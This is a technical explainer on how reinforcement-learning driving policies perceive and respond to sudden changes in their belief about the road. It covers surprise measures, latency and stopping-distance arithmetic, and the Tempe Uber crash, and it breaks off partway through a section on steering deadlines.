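# How self-driving policies trained by reinforcement learning react to sudden changes in what they perceive, and when a reaction is good enough

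## How an automated vehicle perceives, decides and learns

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. Many times a second, it measures its surroundings, estimates what is there and what other road users will do, and uses those estimates to set a speed and path. Its policy is the function that maps what the vehicle has observed to its next driving action. Engineers can write a policy by hand, fit it to recordings of human drivers, or train it by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the policy learns by trial and error, nearly always in a simulator, to maximise a numerical reward. All these policies act on estimates that can change during a manoeuvre.

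An automated car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic in a country that drives on the right. An approaching driver slows down, apparently to let it through, and the car begins to turn. Then the other driver stops slowing and keeps coming. The turn was reasonable a moment ago but now leads towards a collision. The front of the car is already in the opposite lane, and it has to brake or get clear.

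Lecerf (2022) trained policies on a simulated junction of this kind for *Robust Learning for Autonomous Agents in Stochastic Environments*, a doctoral thesis at Renault and the French institute EURECOM. Some oncoming cars were "cooperative" and slowed if the automated car was near the crossing point, while others were "aggressive" and ignored the automated car. A driver can creep forward to find out which kind is coming, as Lecerf notes, but cannot know before entering the junction. A car that waits for certainty never moves, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

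### From sensors to steering

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each sensor on its driverless taxis contributes. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, captures the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras read street signs and the colours of traffic lights. Radar tracks velocity and works through rain, fog and dust that would block a camera's view.

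In the older and still common design, a chain of separate programs turns these measurements into motion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) described such a chain at the Honda Research Institute for a left turn at an unsigned T-junction in Mountain View, California. Six lidar units produced a cloud of points. Software discarded the points outside the road, grouped the rest into clusters, and combined the clusters with the output of three radars to detect vehicles. A separate particle filter tracked each vehicle over time by keeping many weighted guesses about it.

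Data on the tracked vehicles went to the policy and to a prediction module. The policy was a neural network that chose between waiting and accelerating at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres per second squared. The prediction module assumed that every other car would hold its speed and drew a region of uncertainty around each one that grew with time. If the automated car's predicted position overlapped one of those regions, the module rejected the action. Actuators for steering, throttle and brakes carry out actions that pass such a check. The margins allowed for some braking and acceleration by other drivers, but the accompanying probability calculation left out any correction by the automated car. The calculation dealt with whether to set off, whereas the problem in the left turn arises after the car has done so.

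End-to-end networks replace most of the chain with one trained model. *IRL-VLA* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which the model takes in sensor data and the car's own speed and acceleration and outputs a future trajectory as a list of positions and headings. Tesla is the best-known advocate. Its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, contrasts the company's network with rival systems that separate perception, planning and control, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. A newer type, the vision-language-action model, builds on a network that handles both images and text, and can produce written reasoning along with the trajectory.

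Waymo objects to pure end-to-end networks because it is hard to find out how they reached a decision. Its own design is a hybrid of the chain and the end-to-end network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into explicit objects and learned numerical codes, a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, and a separate validation layer that checks those trajectories on board. Explicit objects make reactions easier to study, because in a chain or a hybrid an engineer can look up when the tracker registered the oncoming car and at what speed. In a pure end-to-end network, the engineer has to reconstruct this information from activations spread across the network.

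### The decision as a mathematical problem

The standard way to state an RL task formally is as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule, a reward and a discount factor. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, which in a Markov process depends only on the present state and action. *Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Folkers, Rick and Büskens, 2019) defines such a task for a research car exploring a car park. The state contains the car's speed and steering angle, the relative position and orientation of its target, and a coarse grid of obstacles. An action is an acceleration and a rate of change of steering, chosen every tenth of a second. The reward rises as the car nears its target.

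The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

$$\eta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t+1}\right]$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With steps of a tenth of a second and $\gamma=0.99$, a collision five seconds away counts about 60% as much as one happening now. The expectation is an average over everything that might happen, with each outcome, including a rare disaster, weighted by its probability.

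Developers use the reward to specify what they want the car to do. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives its reward in full. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25 points. Hitting another vehicle at $v$ metres per second subtracts $C(1+0.1v)$, where $C$ is adjustable, and each tenth of a second of acceleration or braking above 3 m/s² incurs a small comfort penalty. At the highest settings, which the University of Tartu team used for evaluation, a crash at 10 m/s loses 2 points and a full second of hard braking loses a twentieth as much, so the policy scores better by braking to avoid the crash. Because the strongest braking action is 4 m/s², training cannot make the policy brake harder than that, although the simulated tyres could grip at 6.9 m/s² or more.

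Folkers and colleagues trained their policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is still widely used. The current policy drives for a while in simulation, and the computer records states, actions and rewards. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected return from each state. The update makes an action more probable if it turned out better than the critic estimated, and less probable if it turned out worse. In each round, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move far from the policy that gathered the data. The policy therefore learns from the situations it encounters while driving.

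An MDP assumes that the policy receives the whole state. In the left turn one piece is missing, the other driver's intention. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The policy then has only the history to go on, and it can condense that history into a belief, the probability estimate of what is around the vehicle and what other road users will do. After action $a_t$ and a new observation $o_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule updates the belief $b$:

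$$b_{t+1}(s')\;\propto\;\Pr(o_{t+1}\mid s')\sum_{s}\Pr(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s)$$

The sum updates the old belief to account for the expected motion. The factor in front reweights each possible state by how likely the new measurement would be in that state.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly the vehicle's estimate can change. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to the oncoming driver yielding. It then receives a speed measurement that has probability 0.1 if the driver is yielding and 0.8 if not, which lowers the estimate to 53%. A second such measurement, if its errors are independent of the first, lowers it to 12%. At ten measurements a second, the estimate reverses in a fifth of a second, while the other car may have changed its speed only slightly.

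Many RL driving policies keep no explicit belief of this sort. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator and training system built at Apple that deliberately hides other drivers' goals and driving styles from the policy. The policy receives their positions and speeds but not their accelerations, and it is a feed-forward network with no memory of earlier steps. If an oncoming driver has a change of mind, the policy's input reflects it only once the driver's speed or position changes. Of the two networks that Sisask and colleagues trained, one has a memory and the other uses only information from the present moment. *CLEAR* (2026) also defines its policy on observations (camera images, the car's speed, navigation data and a text prompt), and the network must infer the rest.

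### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation in its standard J3016. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road continuously and intervenes when necessary. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task and the human may stop watching, but must take over on request. At Level 4 the system also performs the fallback, the manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a state of reduced risk when the system cannot continue driving. Level 3 and 4 systems drive only within their operational design domain, the conditions the developer designed them for, such as particular streets, speeds and weather.

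The levels divide responsibility rather than rank technology, as Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dossier for European approval, explains at length. The dossier places Full Self-Driving (Supervised) at Level 2, so it is not an ADS in the strict sense, and the human at the wheel is supposed to correct it when it reacts badly to a surprise. Waymo's taxis operate at Level 4 and have nobody at the wheel.

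### Where developers use reinforcement learning

RL was tried on real cars early, on a small scale. The British company Wayve began with a car that learned to drive in a day, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. The car learned to follow a lane, and its only feedback was a safety driver's interventions. Folkers and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator at speeds up to 12 km/h, then used it to drive a full-size car. In 2025 and 2026, developers mostly use RL in two other ways.

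One is self-play, which *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines as every vehicle in a simulated scene drawing its actions from a single shared policy. Each car therefore practises against copies of itself. The simulators are fast because they represent the world as objects and lanes and don't render camera images. A full Gigaflow run covers 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one eight-processor machine and uses no human driving data. Sisask and colleagues are attempting something similar on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and aim to drive a real car there, but their policies still fall short of Gigaflow's.

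Companies also use self-play. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving technology, builds its driving policy on a self-play framework called Artificial Community Intelligence. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, describes the idea as "fully productized" in Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*. The truck-automation company PlusAI deliberately makes its simulated traffic difficult, and its *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of ordering 60% of the simulated drivers to change lanes at the same time. On PlusAI's trucks, a separate layer checks the learned policy's candidate paths for collisions before the truck follows one. However, a policy trained by self-play learns from copies of itself rather than from people. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to deployment, because a policy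 that only maximises reward may drive in ways that people nearby cannot anticipate.

The second use of RL is to fine-tune a network that developers have first trained to imitate human drivers. Imitation confines a policy to what the demonstrations contain, as *SimWAM* (2026) argues. It also measures how closely the policy matches an expert rather than how well the car drives. Most imitation training is open-loop, meaning that the network predicts actions for recorded scenes and its mistakes don't affect what it sees next. In closed-loop training, each action changes the next observation, so the network trains in situations that its own errors create.

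The methods differ in how much freedom they give the RL stage. *MindDrive* (2025), from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the carmaker Xiaomi, applies trial and error to a finite list of driving decisions expressed in words, because exploring continuous steering and speed is inefficient. *CLEAR* learns a correction to the path that the imitation-trained model proposes. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) uses RL to improve the model's written reasoning and to make its actions agree with that reasoning. NVIDIA also used RL to post-train the successor, the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* recommends this larger model, among other uses, as a teacher for smaller models that run in the car.

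*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes RL fine-tuning as still at an early stage, with rewards that need much hand-engineering and training that is often unstable. RL also takes a lot of computation. It needs a great many trial steps, and *OPTED* (2026) notes that an end-to-end network needs newly simulated sensor data for each one.

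Waymo and Tesla, whose cars are the most closely watched in the United States, both say they use RL. Waymo trains its driving model in a simulator with rewards and penalties, aided by an automated critic that grades the driving, and also lists RL among the techniques in its validation layer. Tesla's April 2026 release notes for version 14.3 list an upgraded RL stage of training, harder examples drawn from customers' cars, and added rewards for "proactive safety" around small animals. Electrek printed the notes in full in *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*.

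Waymo's account and Tesla's notes do not give the reward function, the algorithm or the share of the final behaviour that comes from RL. The Tartu team has published the exact penalty for a collision, but its policy has not yet driven in Tartu's traffic. For the cars already carrying passengers, outsiders do not know how the reward weighs a collision against a hard stop. When one of these cars brakes late, they also cannot tell whether RL shaped the response, whether it came from imitation of human drivers, or whether a separate safety layer overrode the policy.

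## What a sudden change in the perceived environment is

Whichever part of the software decides when to brake, its only information about the road is the system's belief. A sudden perceived change is therefore a large change in that belief, over a time comparable to the time the vehicle needs to act on it. *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning* (Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and Michiardi, 2022) studies last-second changes of this kind in a simulated left turn like the one in Lecerf's thesis.

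The time needed to act includes computing a response, building up braking force and completing the manoeuvre. It depends on the vehicle and its speed, so a change that is sudden for a loaded truck at 80 km/h may be routine for a taxi at 20 km/h.

### Measuring the change

Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, proposed a measure of how far an observation moves a belief, and meant it to apply to any observer, from a single neuron to an engineered system. Their Bayesian surprise is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the belief after the observation from the belief before it:

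$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_{\text{after}}\,\|\,b_{\text{before}})=\sum_{s} b_{\text{after}}(s)\,\log_2\frac{b_{\text{after}}(s)}{b_{\text{before}}(s)}$$

The sum is over the possible states $s$, and base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. An observation that does not change the belief has zero surprise.

Suppose the system gives an oncoming driver a 90% chance of yielding, and new evidence lowers that to 10%. There are two states, yielding and not yielding, and the surprise is

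$$0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.9}+0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx 2.5\ \text{bits}.$$

A fall in the estimated probability from 90% to 80% comes to only 0.06 bits of surprise. A fall from 50% to 10% comes to 0.53 bits, about a fifth of the surprise of a fall from 90% to 10%, because the initial estimate was less confident. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) gives the example of a driver who firmly believes that a pedestrian will wait at the crossing, and then sees the pedestrian walk out.

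The formula does not include time, so it cannot distinguish a sudden change from a slow one. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues at Waymo add a history window $h$. They compare the current prediction of where a road user will be at a given moment with the prediction made $h$ seconds earlier for the same moment. They tried this on two events recorded by Waymo cars: a car cutting in front of its neighbour and a car stopping abruptly during a right turn. Shorter windows gave lower peaks of surprise, because the two predictions had less time to diverge.

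Simple arithmetic shows the size of this effect. In the earlier example of the left turn, two measurements a tenth of a second apart lowered the chance of yielding from 90% to 53% and then to 12%. Measured step by step, the surprise is 0.65 bits and then 0.53 bits. Measured across both steps at once, it is 2.4 bits, or twice the sum. A monitor that compares only successive updates can therefore underrate a reversal that took a fifth of a second. The definition of a sudden change needs a window about as long as the time needed to act:

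$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_t\,\|\,b_{t-h})\ \ge\ \kappa,\qquad h\approx\text{time needed to act}$$

The mathematics does not fix the threshold $\kappa$. In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe the same trade-off for human drivers, whose response they model as a belief crossing a threshold. With a low threshold the driver reacts fast but sometimes overreacts, and with a high one the driver may react too late. They also point out that a surprised driver does not always have to act. If the braking car is far ahead, the driver need only update the belief and slow down later. A sudden change calls for a corrective reaction only if it reveals or creates a conflict.

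KL divergence is one of several measures of surprise, and Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, accept that no universal formula exists. Two of KL divergence's faults matter for driving. First, it counts all new information, even when that information is unsurprising. If a car on a motorway has its indicator on, it may be about to change lanes, or its driver may have forgotten to switch the indicator off. Neither would be surprising, but learning which is true still raises the divergence. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues therefore designed a variant called Antithesis, which counts only outcomes that had below-average probability before and have since become more probable. Second, KL divergence ignores the distance between predicted positions. Ding and colleagues replace it with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how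 far probability has to move to turn one prediction into the other, so a predicted position that is ten metres off counts more than one that is one metre off.

A more serious limitation applies to any measure in this family. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) points out that each new observation moves the belief less as data accumulate, so the observer becomes "stubborn" and rare but meaningful anomalies can pass with little surprise. A low reading may therefore mean either that nothing has happened or that the system has failed to take in what happened.

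### Four kinds of change

A belief can change because the world has changed. This happened in both events that Waymo recorded, when one car cut in and another stopped.

The perceived environment can also change because the car discovers something that was already there, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van or another driver's intention. Intentions are a borderline case because, as Lecerf notes, an engineer may treat them either as random, in which case a driver who stops yielding has changed the world, or as a hidden variable that the car can infer. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) takes the second view. Its planner models each nearby driver as having a hidden type, calculates the driver's acceleration from the change in velocity between two steps, and updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule.

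Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a case like this in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. An empty robotaxi predicted that a car approaching from the side would keep going, so it slowed and steered right, according to Carrier Management (2025). The other driver stopped to let it pass, and the vehicles collided. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles to change the software. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the company attributed the problem to an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds above 40 mph (64 km/h). Misplaced confidence also produces the largest surprise in the formula above.

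The other two kinds start inside the system. It may correct its own mistake, for instance when it reclassifies an object or recovers one that the tracker had lost. Or it may make a new mistake, for instance when it takes a reflection for an object, a sensor drops out, or one radar interferes with another. Because of the risk of radar interference, Uber switched off the factory-fitted emergency braking on its Volvo test cars whenever its own system was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that Uber's radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies, and that both companies expected them to misread each other's signals.

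Each kind calls for something different.

| What has happened | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| The world has changed | A car cuts in | Brake or steer if there is a conflict, and predict from the new motion |
| Something already there has come to light | A pedestrian comes into view from behind a van | Brake or steer if there is a conflict, and allow for others hidden in the same place |
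| The system has corrected a mistake | The tracker reclassifies or recovers an object | Keep the object's earlier positions and plan again from them; brake harder if the mistake used up time, or release the brakes if the hazard was false |
| The system has made a new mistake | A phantom object appears, or a sensor drops out | For a phantom, avoid a violent manoeuvre while other sensors check; for a dropout, assume that the last known objects are still there, and slow down |

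When it acts, the policy often can't tell which row applies. Suppose a bicycle appears in the lane 20 metres ahead, where the system detected nothing a tenth of a second earlier. The rider may have swerved in or come out from behind a van. The tracker may have misclassified the rider as part of a hedge until now, or the bicycle may be a reflection. A policy is a function of its input, so if all four cases produce the same input, it has to treat them alike, however long it has trained. Memory of earlier inputs helps if those inputs differed between the cases, but some policies, such as the one trained in Gigaflow, have no memory.

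Base rates can make the problem worse. If a real cyclist appears in this way once in 100,000 sensor frames and a phantom once in 10,000, ten out of eleven such appearances are phantoms. A system that dismisses them all would be right most of the time but would hit the real cyclist. Reacting to all of them can also cause crashes. In April 2024, according to NHTSA, a Zoox test car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle ran into its rear. Further measurements usually show whether the cyclist is real, since a phantom is unlikely to persist in lidar, radar and camera data together. But at 44 mph (71 km/h), the car travels two metres for every tenth of a second spent checking.

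### Gradual change and distribution shift

In a gradual change, the belief may shift just as far, but slowly enough for ordinary driving to keep up. Engström and colleagues describe a driver following another car towards a red light. The driver expects the car in front to slow down and may already be slowing too, so its brake lights don't surprise the driver. They contrast this with a car that approaches steadily on a side road and fails to give way when it should. That car is visible throughout, and it is hard to say exactly when the hazard began. Only the observer's belief that it will give way collapses, and this may happen quickly or slowly depending on how the observer judges its speed.

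Distribution shift means that the situation lies outside the policy's training data, and it need not be sudden. A policy trained on dry roads may drive through snow for an hour, outside its training data the whole time, without one abrupt change in its belief. Conversely, a cut-in can be sudden even if the policy practised it many times in training. Itti and Baldi similarly distinguish surprise from statistical outliers. An observation that is very improbable under every hypothesis is an outlier, but it hardly changes the belief because it does not favour one hypothesis over another.

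The two can also occur together. Lecerf and colleagues trained their policies only against aggressive drivers, so a cooperative driver who slows down was outside the training data from the start of the encounter. The sudden change came later, when the other car's speed was no longer consistent with an aggressive driver. By then the automated car might have to speed up, because a car that slows more than expected can also end up in its path.

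Sudden changes are also probably rare in recorded driving. In nuScenes, a widely used public collection of driving recordings, fewer than 10% of the scenarios involve significant interaction between road users, according to Ding and colleagues. For a policy trained on such recordings, a cut-in may therefore be both sudden and unfamiliar. Broader training data makes it less unfamiliar but doesn't give the car more time to react.

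### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone, and that Uber's poor assessment of safety risks contributed. The crash is relevant to corrective reactions in general but not to RL, because the decisive steps followed fixed rules that Uber's engineers had chosen.

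The car's log shows what the system took the woman to be, and where it expected her to go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the lane to the left |
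| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Two design rules explain the pattern. Each time the system changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It also assigned no goal to anything classed as "other" and treated it as stationary. The system therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a history, the system assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane.

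The crash fits the definition of a sudden change, but only if the definition is applied to the system's belief about whether the woman would be in the car's path, which was the belief that mattered for braking. That belief went from "in the next lane" to "fully in the way" between 2.5 and 1.2 seconds before impact. By the NTSB's figures, the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph with full braking, so the belief reversed in less time than the car needed to stop. The system's belief about what the object was jumped repeatedly from 5.2 seconds before impact onwards. A surprise measure applied to that belief would have registered every jump, but only the last, at 1.2 seconds, led the system to recognise an imminent collision.

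Dinparastdjadid and colleagues argue that a surprise measure needs a relevance filter, so that it counts only behaviour that could affect the observer's own driving. A filter that relies on predicted paths can miss relevant changes. In the Tempe crash, it would have discarded the early reclassifications as irrelevant because the predicted paths were wrong.

The woman had been walking across the road, within range of the sensors, for more than five seconds. Nothing on the road changed suddenly 1.2 seconds before impact; the system was correcting its own mistake, although it still classed her as a bicycle. Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018 that kept an object's history when its classification changed and allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new version identified her as a pedestrian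 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it. The update contained other changes too, so the simulation cannot show how much the retained history contributed. It does show that, with the same street and measurements, different software could predict her path early enough to brake in a controlled way instead of reversing its prediction at the last second.

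The route was familiar. Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times, and the company's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The system did not give such pedestrians a goal of crossing, and this gap in its design was present before the car set off.

Once the system recognised the emergency, it held back its braking for one second so that the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber called this step action suppression. It had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. The system did not alert the operator when the wait began. Uber explained that it feared false alarms would set off extreme manoeuvres for no reason. In terms of the four kinds of change, the rule gave the system time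 to check whether it had just made a new mistake, but delayed braking by a second whenever the hazard was real.

In Tempe the wait lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. When it ended, the software calculated that its permitted braking could not prevent the collision. Its rules did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of a crash, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian. Removing the wait alone would not have been enough, because under the 5 m/s³ limit braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds were left when the wait began.

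The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression might be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected to combining the delay with a rule against braking for a crash the car could no longer avoid, and to the loss of Volvo's own emergency braking as a backup. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and left Volvo's system switched on. It also removed the one-second wait, raised the limit on how fast deceleration could change to 20 m/s³, and let the car brake hard even when this could only soften the impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms afterwards, but by then its cars were driving at no more than 25 mph.

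## How much time a correction has

Uber's system in Tempe recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. In such an emergency, part of the remaining time passes before the brakes begin to work, and the car has to stop or get clear in the rest.

### The parts of latency

Latency is the time between an event becoming detectable and the vehicle's motion changing in response. First, a camera or lidar has to record the scene in its next frame. Perception software detects the object in that frame, and a tracker usually needs several more frames to confirm that the object is real. The policy then computes an action, the computer sends a command to the brakes, and the braking force builds up.

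*An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for the middle of this chain on a production computer at Sony Honda Mobility. The time from camera exposure to finished plan averages 296 milliseconds (ms), within a budget of 350 ms. Sensor capture and motion control have separate budgets. In an earlier design, the program that merges the sensor data ran on a fixed 100 ms cycle, so one late input could delay the plan by a full cycle. The new design merges the data as soon as everything from the same exposure has arrived. Because of delays like the one in the earlier design, *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) requires a limit on the total delay even when every component meets its own deadline.

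A small neural network may account for very little of the total delay. In *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), the median time from image capture to motor command was 59.5 ms, of which the network took 2.5 ms. Large models take longer. In *FlashDrive* (2026), Li, Liang and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, with 10 billion parameters, needs 717 ms for each plan on a workstation graphics card, which they cut to 151 ms. *AutoMoT* (2026) lists 430 ms for one rival vision-language-action model and 7.7 seconds for another. Checking a plan also takes time. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), an RL planner that revises trajectories it predicts will end in a collision, takes 434 ms with its best settings and 357 ms without the corrections.

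Developers can reduce latency by splitting the model into a slow part and a fast part. AutoMoT reaches 37 ms by reusing reasoning that its slow part has already finished. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs a large video model in the background, which takes 942 ms per update, while a small network takes 110 ms to combine the latest background output with the current camera images. By then, the background output describes the scene as it was 1.0 to 1.9 seconds ago. If a pedestrian stepped out half a second ago, only the current images show them. Withholding those images from the small network reduced its success rate in emergency-braking tests from 88% to 62%. A latency figure for a split model therefore needs a note of which inputs reach the fast part directly.

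### When the clock starts

Measured reaction time depends heavily on when timing starts. In Tempe, Uber's system sounded its alert 5.4 seconds after the first radar detection and 1.0 second after it recognised the emergency.

*Provident Vehicle Detection at Night for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2021) measures detection time from even earlier, when the glow from an oncoming car's headlights first becomes visible. People took 0.8 seconds on average. A detector working from single frames was half a second faster than people and 2.1 seconds faster than a vision system then in production. However, a plausibility check passed an object on only after at least five frames. Measuring from first detection would leave out the time between the glow and the detection, and measuring from confirmation would also leave out the wait for those frames.

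Detection can be slow for reasons unrelated to computing speed. *A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving* (2020) reports a test in which another car blocked part of the view, and the system needed an average of 390 ms before it could draw a box around an oncoming car. Some systems skip sensor frames to save computation. In one case in *Advancing Frame-Dropping in Multi-Object Tracking-by-Detection Systems Through Event-Based Detection Triggering* (2023), this delayed detection by four frames, or 0.4 seconds at ten frames a second, when a car emerged from behind an obstruction.

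These differences make comparisons with people unreliable. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) compares the 277 ms latency of a driverless student racing car with 600 to 700 ms for ordinary drivers, though it says a direct comparison is difficult. The car's figure is the time data take to pass through the software, while the drivers' figure includes the time taken to notice that something is wrong.

Many real conflicts also have no clear beginning. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues suggest measuring response time from when surprising evidence first appears. Waymo's reference model of a human driver, described in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), does this and responds faster when the evidence builds up faster. Drivers also sometimes choose to brake late. *A New Approach to Customization of Collision Warning Systems to Individual Drivers* (2014) reports that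 drivers who were further from a traffic light when it turned yellow took longer to brake, probably because they could safely wait.

### Stopping distance and impact speed

Suppose a car travels at speed $v$, its latency is $\tau$, and it then brakes with constant deceleration $a$. During the latency it covers $v\tau$. It then takes $v/a$ seconds to stop, at an average speed of $v/2$, so braking adds $v^2/(2a)$. The total is the stopping distance, which Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, use to explain why latency matters:

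$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If the obstacle is stationary and the gap $D$ is shorter than this, the car hits it at

$$v_{\text{impact}}=\sqrt{v^2-2a\,(D-v\tau)}\qquad\text{for } D>v\tau,$$

and at its full original speed if $D\le v\tau$.

Brakes do not reach full force at once. If the deceleration rises evenly over $t_b$ seconds, the effect is almost the same as adding $t_b/2$ to the latency. The 1.4-second build-up under Uber's original limit therefore added the equivalent of about 0.7 seconds of latency. The company's later limit reduces that to less than 0.2 seconds. At 44 mph (71 km/h), a car travels almost ten metres in the time saved.

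The table below applies the formulas to a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead and stops. It assumes the car brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one. The shorter latency, 0.5 seconds, is roughly Saito and colleagues' figure plus an allowance for sensor capture, motion control and brake build-up. The longer latency, 1 second, allows for a slower model or a longer confirmation.

| Speed | Latency | Road | Stopping distance | Impact speed at 15 m |
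|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.5 s | Dry | 9.1 m | Stops in time |
| 30 km/h | 0.5 s | Wet | 12.8 m | Stops in time |
| 30 km/h | 1.0 s | Dry | 13.3 m | Stops in time |
| 30 km/h | 1.0 s | Wet | 17.0 m | 14 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 0.5 s | Dry | 20.7 m | 32 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 0.5 s | Wet | 31.1 m | 41 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 1.0 s | Dry | 27.7 m | 48 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 1.0 s | Wet | 38.0 m | 49 km/h |

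Speed matters most, since a slow-reacting system on a wet road at 30 km/h needs less distance to stop than a fast-reacting one on a dry road at 50 km/h. Whether latency or grip matters more depends on the speed and on whether the measure is stopping distance or impact speed. At 50 km/h, the wet road adds 10.3 metres to the stopping distance and the extra half second of latency adds 6.9 metres. The extra half second raises the impact speed more, however, because the car then covers nearly the whole 15-metre gap before it starts braking. At 30 km/h, the extra latency adds slightly more stopping distance than the wet road does.

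### The last moment to act

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, or how long until impact if nobody changes speed or course. Required deceleration is the constant braking that would just prevent the collision. For a stationary obstacle it is

$$a_{\text{req}}=\frac{v^2}{2(D-v\tau)}.$$

In the 15-metre example with the shorter latency, the car must brake at 3.2 m/s² from 30 km/h and at 12 m/s² from 50 km/h. The second figure exceeds what the assumed grip allows, even on a dry road.

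The last TTC at which braking suffices is $\tau+v/(2a)$, found by setting the gap equal to the stopping distance and dividing by speed. The second term is half the time the car needs to stop, or 1.05 seconds in Tempe, where the NTSB's stopping time was 2.1 seconds. Braking could in principle have stopped the car from a TTC of 1.2 seconds if the delay before braking, $\tau$, had been no more than 0.15 seconds, but Uber's system waited a full second.

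Steering has a different deadline. To move sideways by $w$ metres at lateral acceleration $a_y$, a car needs $\sqrt{2w/a_y}$ seconds, so the last TTC is

$$\tau+\sqrt{2w/a_y}.$$

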